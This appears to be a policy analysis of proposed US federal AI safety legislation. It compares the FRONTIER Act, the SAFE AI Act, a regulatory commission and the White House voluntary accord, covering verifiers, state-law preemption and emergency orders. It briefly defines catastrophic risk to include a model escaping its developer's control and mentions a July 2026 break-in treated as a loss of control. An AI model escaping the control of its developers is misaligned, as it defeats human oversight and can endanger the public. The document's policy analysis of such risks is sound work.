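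The current arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI), a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for their internal controls were due by 31 January 2027. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the White House AI task force, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*.

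| Proposal | Leader | Who appoints the leader | Main powers | Money | State AI laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Director of the testing centre | Commerce Secretary | Test models, write voluntary standards, analyse verifiers' reports | Up to $100 million a year for three years, if Congress provides it | Overrides laws on the development of models for three years |
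| FRONTIER Act, July bill | An under secretary for rules; the Commerce Secretary for emergencies | Commerce Secretary appoints the under secretary | Write rules, license verifiers, suspend a model | Fees that cover only the registration of developers | Overrides laws on disclosure, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk |
| SAFE AI Act, November outline | None named in the announcement | Not specified in the announcement | Civil penalties and emergency orders | Not mentioned in the announcement | States may add stronger protections |
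| Sunstein's commission | Five members, one of them the chair | The president, with the Senate's consent (assumed) | Investigate, write rules, fine companies, issue emergency orders | Possibly AI companies | Not addressed |
| White House Accord | A task force under the director of national intelligence | The president | None over a company that refuses | Companies pay their own auditors | No effect |

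The voluntary accord leaves much to the companies. Its six signatories choose their own auditors, and developers that never signed have no duties under it. *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security* (Johnson, 2026) reported that Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, asked the administration in October for mandatory standards and independent testing. A coalition of advocacy groups had made a similar demand to the Senate's leaders in September, arguing in a letter published by ARI (2026) that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

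### How the FRONTIER Act would work

The FRONTIER Act would apply to any model trained with more than 10^26 calculations, including those used in later modifications. Companies would have more duties as their revenue and spending on AI increased. The financial limits in the table cover the previous three years.

| Developer | Which companies count | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained such a model or started to | Publish a report with each new model; tell the under secretary about critical incidents within 72 hours |
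| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI | Also publish and follow a safety framework, hire an auditor every year, register, and report regularly on risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI | Also hire a licensed independent verification organisation |

The central term, "catastrophic risk", means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must happen in one of three ways: the model helps someone make or release a weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without real human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

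The bill covers models that a company uses only internally. Under it, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 as a loss of control within 72 hours. To issue an emergency order, the Commerce Secretary would still have needed to find a present or impending risk on the scale the bill describes. After the break-in, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, wanted to add requirements for containing models, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*.

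The under secretary would have 180 days from enactment to finish three rules, all through notice and comment:

1. Minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks.
2. Licensing and supervision of independent verification organisations.
3. Criteria for deciding when a change to a model or a framework is big enough to require new disclosures.

That is very little time, since agencies with a statutory deadline have finished more than a year late on average. But some duties would start even if the rules were late. Large developers would have to publish their frameworks within a year of enactment, and the bill itself lists what the frameworks must cover. A late licensing rule would delay the duty to hire a verifier, because verifiers could not get licences without the rule, and very large developers would not have to hire one until a year after the under secretary had licensed the first.

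A verifier would have access to the developer's records, staff and systems, and would report to the under secretary at least every six months. It would judge whether the developer had reduced a model's risks enough that the benefits outweighed them. If it recommended changes, the developer would have 14 days to explain what it had done or planned to do, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether that was enough. The bill does not clearly oblige the developer to make the changes, so the under secretary might learn of a serious danger that is not yet imminent and be unable to order a remedy.

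The sponsors prefer private verifiers because, as the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) put it, they are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that nobody yet has tests good enough to call a system safe, so Congress should pay a larger group of researchers to invent them through a market in verification, as well as funding the government's testing centre. This is a good argument for allowing several methods, but the under secretary would have to approve every part of a verifier's plan and revoke the licence if technology made its methods obsolete. If the under secretary's office were understaffed, this work could cause the delays that private verification is meant to avoid.

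Developers would also choose their own verifiers, as factories in Gujarat chose their own pollution auditors before researchers changed the system. The FRONTIER Act includes safeguards for verifiers' independence, such as rules on conflicts of interest and a yearly report by the Government Accountability Office. It would also protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless someone can prove wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Victims could still sue the company that made the model, whereas Dean Ball's plan for private governance would have given developers legal protection.

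The under secretary could raise the threshold of 10^26 calculations by rule but could not lower it. This looks like a mistake, because if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, the law would not cover those models until Congress amended it. The European Commission, by contrast, can raise or lower its threshold.

### An office created in one line

The bill establishes this new office only in its list of definitions, where one entry states that the under secretary "shall be appointed by the Secretary". No section sets up an office, authorises a budget or allows it to pay specialists more than ordinary civil servants. The under secretary could charge large developers fees, but only enough to cover the cost of registering them.

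The more generous June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the testing centre from 2027 to 2029, ten times what the centre receives now, and let it pay technical experts above the normal scale. Critics therefore fear that the July bill would give a new under secretary more work than the centre had and far fewer resources. Besides writing the three rules, the under secretary would have to license verifiers, review every incident report from a developer and check disputed redactions.

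The missing budget matters less than it may seem, because an authorisation only permits spending. Congress would still have had to provide the $100 million in a separate law, and it can fund an office without authorising a particular amount. The Commerce Secretary could also lend staff to the office. But the lack of hiring powers is a problem for a regulator that must compete with AI companies for staff. The 180 days would run while the under secretary was still recruiting.

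The secretary of commerce would appoint this under secretary, whereas the president nominates the others and the Senate confirms them. This is probably constitutional, because Congress can let a department head appoint an official whom that head supervises, and it would avoid a long wait for Senate confirmation. But nobody outside the department would question the candidate in public before they took control of the country's main AI safety rules. The department's rapid changes of leader at the testing centre in 2026 give some reason to worry about how it would use this power.

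On 19 November Trahan published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. The summary cannot settle the criticism, because an office's budget and hiring powers depend on the exact wording of the law. The revised bill would address most of the criticism if one section created the office, authorised enough money and let it pay market salaries. Whether to require Senate confirmation is a harder choice, because it would give the under secretary more standing but could leave the post empty while the deadlines passed.

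### Which state laws would Congress override?

Congress can override state law, and the companies are interested in a federal bill mostly because they hope to have one set of rules. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have blocked state laws that specifically regulate how companies develop AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the block would last three years. According to ArcaMax, Trahan's office expected it to cover a California law that requires developers to summarise their training data, as well as part of another California law on marking AI-generated content. States could still have regulated how people use AI.

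*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judges it harmful overall because of the override. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project objected in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

The sponsors narrowed the override in July. The FRONTIER Act would block state duties on AI developers in only three areas: disclosing catastrophic risks, having outsiders check how they manage those risks, and reporting incidents. States could keep laws on child safety, privacy and their own purchases of AI. Public Knowledge dropped its main objection and now supports the bill, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. But the narrower override would be permanent, because the July bill has no three-year limit.

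It would also apply to the state laws most like the bill. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists California's frontier AI law, New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois. The federal duties would be stricter in some ways. For example, the FRONTIER Act gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California usually gives them 15 days. State attorneys general could request the reports and could sue companies that broke the federal law, although their cases would have to wait if the US attorney general sued over the same violations.

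The override has no starting date of its own, so it would apply as soon as the president signed the bill, but large developers would have a year to publish their federal safety frameworks. During that year, California might be unable to enforce its equivalent requirement, and a company could argue that it had no binding duty to publish or follow a framework. The bill bans states from imposing "new" duties, and a court might decide that this spares existing laws, but the sponsors' summary suggests otherwise. Congress could prevent this gap by adding a sentence that keeps each state duty in force until its federal replacement begins.

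Two groups of critics want larger changes. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors would make federal law a minimum that states could exceed, and the advocacy coalition asked the Senate to do the same. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects to the override of state law and to the lack of a channel for whistleblowers. The bill does let anyone, including a company's employees, report an incident confidentially, but *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that it omits the June draft's protection against dismissal for doing so.

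### An emergency, day by day

Suppose an outside evaluator finds that a model already in public use could shut down hospital networks without human help, and that the danger is immediate. Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator would be a licensed verifier and would have to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

The Secretary would have to consult the under secretary but would not need anyone's agreement. Normally the developer must have notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip this if the danger leaves no time. Assume that the referral arrives on day 3 and the Secretary issues an order on day 4:

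1. **Day 4:** The provisional order takes effect when the developer receives it. The developer must suspend the model or restrict its use as ordered.
2. **Day 7:** The Secretary must have sent a copy of the order to four congressional committees.
3. **Day 14:** This is the developer's last day to ask for a hearing.
4. **Day 44:** If the developer asked on day 14, the Secretary must have held the hearing and decided by now.
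5. **Day 48:** The Secretary issues a final order with written findings, just before the provisional order would lapse after 45 days.
6. **Day 138:** The final order lapses after 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 more days at a time, but only with new findings.

The developer could ask the federal district court in Washington to cancel the final order. The court would have to set a timetable within ten days, but the bill sets no deadline for a decision. The order would stay in force until the court ruled, unless the court suspended it. Before day 48, the developer could bring only constitutional claims. The hearing is a limited check because the Secretary who issued the order, or someone the Secretary picked, would run it. A developer could therefore lose its main product for more than six weeks without an ordinary court looking at the evidence.

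The opposite failure is just as possible, because the verifier has to refer the case but the Secretary only has to consider it. If the Secretary thought the warning exaggerated, or the president wanted to protect the company, nobody could force the Secretary to issue an order. Federal officials, including the president, may restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only under the section on emergencies. Congress could reduce this danger by requiring the Secretary to answer every referral in writing within, say, two days and to send the answer to the same committees.

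No bill text describes how Sunstein's commission would vote. The table assumes that it would need three votes out of five to act, and that an evenly split commission would need four out of six, like the Federal Election Commission. It also assumes that both commissions would have emergency powers with the FRONTIER Act's time limits, and that they would take a day longer to act than the Secretary because they would have to vote.

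| | FRONTIER Act | Five-member commission | Evenly split commission | Voluntary scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce Secretary | Commissioners | Commissioners | The developer |
| Votes needed | None; one person decides | Three of five (assumed) | Four of six (assumed) | None |
| Deadline for a decision | None | None (assumed) | None (assumed) | None |
| First order | Day 4 (assumed) | Day 5 (assumed) | Day 5 if both parties agree (assumed) | Whenever the developer chooses |
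| How long it lasts | 45 days | 45 days (assumed) | 45 days (assumed) | As long as the developer chooses |
| Extension | 90 days at a time | 90 days, after another vote (assumed) | 90 days, after another vote (assumed) | The developer decides |
| What can prevent an order | The Secretary refuses | A tie, a lost quorum or a majority against | Three members vote against | The developer refuses |

In an emergency, the extra day would matter much less than whether the commission could reach a decision. A tie on either kind of commission would leave the model in use. The second vote creates another risk, because the president could dismiss enough commissioners after the first order to leave the commission without a quorum. Nobody could then extend the order, and the developer could restore the model on day 50.

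A commission can avoid some of this by letting its chair act alone at first. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, President Carter reorganised the Nuclear Regulatory Commission so that its chair could use the commission's emergency powers without a vote. An AI commission could let its chair suspend a model for a week and require the other members to vote before the week ended. That would be almost as fast as the FRONTIER Act, and the developer would get a decision from several people long before day 48. The law would still have to specify whether the suspension continues after a tied vote.

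Under the voluntary accord, the evaluator would be an auditor hired by the developer. It could warn the company on day 0, and the company might withdraw the model within the hour. Most large developers would have strong reasons to withdraw it if the warning were convincing. But they could also dispute the warning, and the accord gives neither the auditor nor the task force the power to overrule them. A body like the one Demis Hassabis proposed would also lack that power until Congress made its tests compulsory.

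The government might then look for another law, as it did with its export-control order against Anthropic in June 2026. Officials can therefore act fast without a dedicated statute, but the FRONTIER Act would also give the company a hearing and set deadlines.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone knowingly acting with them, and would normally cover modified versions of the model. But no order would help much if the developer had already published the model's weights, because it could not remove copies from other people's computers.

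### What could pass after January 2027?

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed expires then. Supporters of the FRONTIER Act would have to reintroduce it, and the SAFE AI Act's sponsors would be starting from about the same point. Kelley reported in August that Subramanyam wanted a committee vote on the FRONTIER Act in September, but in November Trahan was still preparing a new version.

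Democrats will control the Senate, which could help the bills with stronger duties. Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, would normally become its chair. She and a Republican colleague have already asked for mandatory standards. But most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats will also need Republican support, and President Trump can veto whatever passes.

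The FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act outline, Lieu's bill and Sunstein's plan would all let a public body act against a model in an emergency. None of the three congressional proposals would clearly require a licence before every release. The president ruled out compulsory licensing in his June 2026 order, so he may find these proposals easier to accept. An office inside an existing department seems more likely than a commission, because Obernolte and Trahan chose that design in both versions of the most developed plan.

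The hardest question to settle will probably be how far a federal law should override state laws. California's law is already in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, so developers will have duties in large states whether or not Congress acts. Companies therefore have a reason to want a federal law, while supporters of the state laws have a reason to refuse a weak one. The FRONTIER Act's narrower override could be a basis for compromise, especially if states could enforce their own duties until the federal ones began. Maloy's support for the SAFE AI Act also shows that some Republicans want to leave states some room to regulate.

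Even a quick agreement might produce no rules until the last days of the current presidential term. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act on 30 June 2027, the three rules would be due on 27 December. If they were 386 days late, the average for rules with a statutory deadline, they would arrive on 16 January 2029, four days before the next president takes office. If the under secretary licensed the first verifier that same day, the largest developers would have until January 2030 to hire one. Before then, the new Congress could use the Congressional Review Act to cancel the licensing rule. The Commerce Secretary's emergency power, however, would begin when the president signed the law.
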